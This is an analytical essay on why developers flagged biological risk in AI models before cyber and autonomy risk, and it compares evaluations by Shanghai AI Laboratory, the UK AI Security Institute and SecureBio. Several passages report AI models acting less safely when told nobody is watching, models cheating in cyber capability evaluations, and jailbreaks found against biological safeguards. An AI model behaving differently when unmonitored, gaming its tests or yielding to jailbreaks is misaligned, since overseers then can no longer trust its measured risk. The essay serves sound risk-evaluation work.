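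If SecureBio is right, the popular explanation is largely backwards. Inexpensive question sets did help put biology on developers' lists and let developers watch its scores rise. But cyber had equally inexpensive tests, so low cost cannot explain why biology was flagged first. Biology differed in 2025 because its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, while models were still failing the harder tests in cyber and autonomy.

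Google's decision on Gemini 3 Pro supports the same conclusion. Early results from a laboratory trial and other more realistic evidence seem to have reduced Google's uncertainty about biological risk, although its new definition of the threshold may also have contributed.

OpenAI fits this account less well than Anthropic does. ChatGPT agent scored low on the laboratory protocol questions, so at least one test still provided evidence of lower risk. OpenAI flagged the model for biological risk anyway, more because it was willing to act despite uncertainty than because it had run out of such tests.

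## Does the order hold when one evaluator tests every domain?

Each developer chooses its own tests, thresholds and standard of proof, so the order of the flags reflects those choices as well as what the models can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several differences between the companies' policies, including how they define thresholds, how often they test, and how much room they leave between a test result and the threshold. Having one outside body test every domain removes some of this variation. If biology still comes first in its results, models' abilities explain part of the order; otherwise, the developers' thresholds and caution must explain more of it.

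Three organisations have made such a comparison. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the UK AI Security Institute both found biology ahead in 2025, but SecureBio concluded in 2026 that cyber had come first.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025, the month OpenAI flagged ChatGPT agent. The laboratory tested 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and sorted them into green, yellow and red zones for each kind of risk. Developers can release a green model as usual, should add safeguards to a yellow one, and should stop developing or deploying a red one. The line between green and yellow is an early warning, so it is closer to Google's alert threshold than to the thresholds used for the flags.

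No model crossed the yellow line in cyber or in what the laboratory calls uncontrolled AI R&D. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. The 18 models tested did not include Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, so the laboratory saw a warning sign in biology even in models that their developers had not flagged.

That is the same order as the flags at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the scores behind it are less clear-cut.

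| Test | Experts | Best model | Yellow line | Did models cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 capture-the-flag challenges | None given | 25% (DeepSeek-R1) | 40% | No |
| 15 simulated attacks, weighted score | None given | 41.7% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 50% | No |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols, average of two tests | 58.7% | 55.0% (o4-mini) | 58.7% | No |
| Hazardous biological knowledge (WMDP) | 60.5% | 87.7% (o4-mini) | Part of a combined score | Most did, on the combined score |

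The threshold for protocol troubleshooting is the experts' average score, and no model reached it. o4-mini came within four points, and the laboratory thought better prompting might have taken some models past the threshold. In its summary, the laboratory still gave protocol troubleshooting the same rating as the two cyber tests.

Most models did end up in the yellow zone for hazardous knowledge, but the laboratory built that score partly from refusals. It averaged four numbers to get the line. Two are experts' error rates on knowledge tests (39.5 percent on WMDP, and an assumed 20 percent on predicting whether proteins are toxic). The other two are minimum refusal rates of 80 percent on dangerous requests:

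(39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 4 ≈ 55

A model that scores below 55 is in the yellow zone. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 35 and o4-mini scored 49, so Qwen looks riskier by this measure. Qwen answered fewer of the knowledge questions correctly, but it also refused far fewer of the dangerous requests.

Refusals don't belong in a comparison with the flags, because developers test versions of their models without safety training. Leaving out the refusals lowers the line to about 30. The laboratory ran some models both with and without extended reasoning, for 21 configurations in all. Of these, 18 are still on the yellow side, and the other three are small models. So the lead in biological knowledge does not depend on the refusals, although the expert score on WMDP comes from only two people.

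In cyber, the laboratory based its lines on performance instead. It also gave the models four sets of cyber knowledge questions, and they scored well. DeepSeek-R1 got 94.6 percent on one set but solved only a quarter of the hacking challenges. Llama-3.1-8B got 83 percent on the same set and solved none of the challenges. The laboratory reported no expert scores and set no yellow line for these questions, so models may have overtaken the experts there too. In effect, its headline result compares knowledge in biology with performance in cyber. Comparing knowledge in both domains might have shown a much smaller lead for biology, or none.

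Models did lag in hacking, though. Human teams had solved all 40 challenges in competitions, and models rarely solved one that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. No model completed the one scenario that required chaining attacks through two connected networks.

We can learn less from the exact position of the cyber lines, because Shanghai AI Laboratory based them on its own results. Six of the 21 configurations would have reached the line for the hacking challenges if it had been 20 percent instead of 40. The laboratory also stopped each challenge after 30 messages, and the UK AI Security Institute has since found that raising an agent's computing limits changes its measured ability. The laboratory conceded that it could not rule out a crossing in cyber either, so its conclusions about the two domains differ by less than its summary implies.

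Its result for AI research has little to do with the autonomy flags. The laboratory told models that it was monitoring them, or that it was not, and checked whether they behaved less safely when they believed nobody was watching. That is a test of deception. A model could pass it easily and still be an excellent AI researcher, or fail it and be a hopeless one. (DeepSeek-R1 did fall on the wrong side of the line in one of the two experiments, despite the statement that no model had.)

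The laboratory's findings are also not fully independent of the flags, because it cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions as signs that biological risk was growing quickly. Its February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 newer models and added 17 harder attack scenarios but did not repeat the biology tests, so it cannot show whether the lead lasted.

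### The UK AI Security Institute's comparisons with experts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests on more than 30 models. The institute wrote its own biology questions and did not publish them, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

| Domain | Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
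| Biology | More than 280 open-ended questions | Above experts for the first time in early 2024 | Up to 60% above experts | People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% |
| Biology and chemistry | Questions on troubleshooting experiments | Above experts for the first time in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts | Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry |
| Cyber | Apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% | Less than a year of experience |
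| Cyber | Expert-level tasks | None completed | First ones completed | Usually more than ten years of experience |
| Autonomy | Software tasks of an hour or more | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% | Time a human expert would need |

Models overtook biologists on the questions at the start of 2024 and first completed an expert-level cyber task in 2025. By these milestones, biology was ahead by roughly a year or more, longer than the seven months between OpenAI's first flags in the two domains.

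But the cyber standard was harder to meet. The biologists answered fewer than four in ten questions correctly, so a model could beat them while getting most of the questions wrong. To reach expert level in cyber, a model has to complete a task that usually takes a decade's experience. The apprentice-level tasks are a fairer comparison, and models still failed half of those in 2025. However, the institute gave no success rate for human apprentices, who may fail many of these tasks too.

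Biology's lead over cyber was clearest on questions and much less obvious on tasks with many connected steps. In one computer-based biology task, models had to find DNA sequences in online databases and combine them into a working design. They became good at finding the sequences but struggled to complete the design, with errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order. In a cyber test on a simulated network with nine stages, models increasingly completed the first stage, but success rates on the second and third remained low.

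The UK AI Security Institute also warned that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give, so it had people use the models. Non-experts who wrote a laboratory protocol with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people with only the internet (95 percent range 2.8 to 7.9). It added that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

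The laboratory result is weaker evidence than the protocol result. The institute did not report how novices without a model did on the same tasks. In the Active Site trial, which had such a group, models gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks, and people who used them more did no better at cell culture. Someone whose experiment is going well may also have more reason to keep consulting the model.

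The results for cyber and autonomy were close. By mid-2025, models had a 50 percent chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert a little over an hour, and they completed more than 40 percent of software tasks of about that length. OpenAI flagged autonomy risk nine months after it first flagged cyber risk. These tests don't show a cyber lead that could explain the delay, although well-defined software tasks are only a part of AI research.

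The institute's results also don't explain the timing of the first biological flag. Models had been outscoring experts on the biology questions for more than a year when Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4. Because the institute combined its results and left most models unnamed, readers cannot check whether the flagged models stood out from the rest.

The institute did find that safeguards differed clearly between domains. It looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Finding one that worked on biological requests took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Jailbreaks for other kinds of dangerous request were often much easier to find. This shows that developers had put more effort into biological safeguards, as the flags would lead one to expect. The institute suggested that a category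 with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without hindering legitimate users. That supports the idea that a biological flag had fewer drawbacks for developers than a cyber flag.

Since then, the UK AI Security Institute has mostly reported on one domain at a time, and the cyber results have changed fastest. In December 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By the following spring, its estimate had fallen to a few months. Claude Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models in multi-step attack simulations, which had been their main weakness. Some scores may be too high, because the institute reported in July 2026 finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But cheating alone would not explain the break-ins at real organisations that summer.

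### SecureBio's chart

SecureBio's essay on the "Bio Mythos" moment includes a chart that relates models' cyber capabilities to their biological ones. SecureBio concludes that cyber capabilities came first and biological ones are catching up.

SecureBio calculates a biology index by the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its public dashboard covers nine companies and more than a dozen measures over three years, and SecureBio runs every model through the same procedure. This is a good way to see whether biological ability is rising and which models have more of it. But an index has no natural unit of danger, so a score of 150 on a cyber index and 140 on a biological one would not show that a model was more dangerous in cyber.

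The claim that cyber came first therefore rests on both the chart and SecureBio's point that a model can attack computers directly, whereas biological work needs a person in the laboratory. SecureBio also reports that after Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public, government officials worried that users could get around its safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide until the department lifted the restrictions. This is evidence that officials were alarmed about cyber risk, but their alarm is not a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

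If answering questions were the measure, SecureBio's test results would put biology before cyber. Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored the median virologist in February 2024, about two years before Mythos. Results on the practical tasks of ABC-Bench are less one-sided. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models consistently matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented procedures, but had more mixed results when a task called for biological creativity. SecureBio can therefore reasonably say both that models overtook experts in biology early and that dangerous capability arrived first in cyber.

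### Three different scales

A model can beat experts at answering questions, complete the tasks that experts do, or make real attacks more likely to succeed. These are different scales, and the order of the domains can change from one to another.

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of biology questions correctly, while experts answer 40 percent. In cyber, the model answers 55 percent correctly and experts answer 70 percent. Biology is ahead on this scale. Now suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker has the right advice and someone carries it out properly, and that the model's question score is the chance that its advice is right. In biology, a novice carries out the model's advice by hand and does so properly 10 percent of the time. In cyber, the model carries out the advice itself and does so properly 40 percent of the time. Without the model, a novice in either domain finds the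 right advice 20 percent of the time and carries it out properly 10 percent of the time.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, model against experts | 60% against 40% | 55% against 70% |
| Who does the work, and how often it goes right | Novice, 10% | Model, 40% |
| Success without the model | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% |
| Success with the model | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | 0.55 × 0.4 = 22% |
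| Increase | 4 points | 20 points |

The model beats the experts only in biology, yet for the same number of attempts it adds five times as many successful attacks in cyber as in biology. Even perfect advice would raise the success rate in biology only to 10 percent, because the novice would still spoil most of the work. The model would add more harm in biology than in cyber only if a successful biological attack did more than five times as much damage as a successful cyber attack.

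GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on SecureBio's virology test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. It was also the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's multi-step attack simulations. It carried out the whole simulated attack by itself, but no published trial has shown that it helps a novice complete the equivalent laboratory work.

### What a common evaluator cannot remove

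Shanghai AI Laboratory and the UK AI Security Institute each used their own methods to test every domain, but neither used the same kind of measure throughout. Both compared models' answers with experts' in biology and mainly measured task completion in cyber, much as Anthropic and OpenAI had done. The agreement among all four is therefore weaker evidence for the order than it seems, because they might have found a different order if they had started with cyber knowledge and long biological tasks.

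A better comparison would use both kinds of test in both domains. The UK AI Security Institute already has some of the parts, but it would also need cyber questions with expert scores, like its biology questions, and biological tasks graded by years of experience, like its cyber tasks. If models then overtook biologists before cyber experts on both questions and tasks, the case that their abilities explain the order would be much stronger. The evaluator would still have to decide which professionals count as equivalent, because there is no common scale for ranking a virologist with a doctorate against a hacker with ten years' experience. It would also have to decide how hard to make each set of questions, because models would overtake either expert sooner on easier ones.
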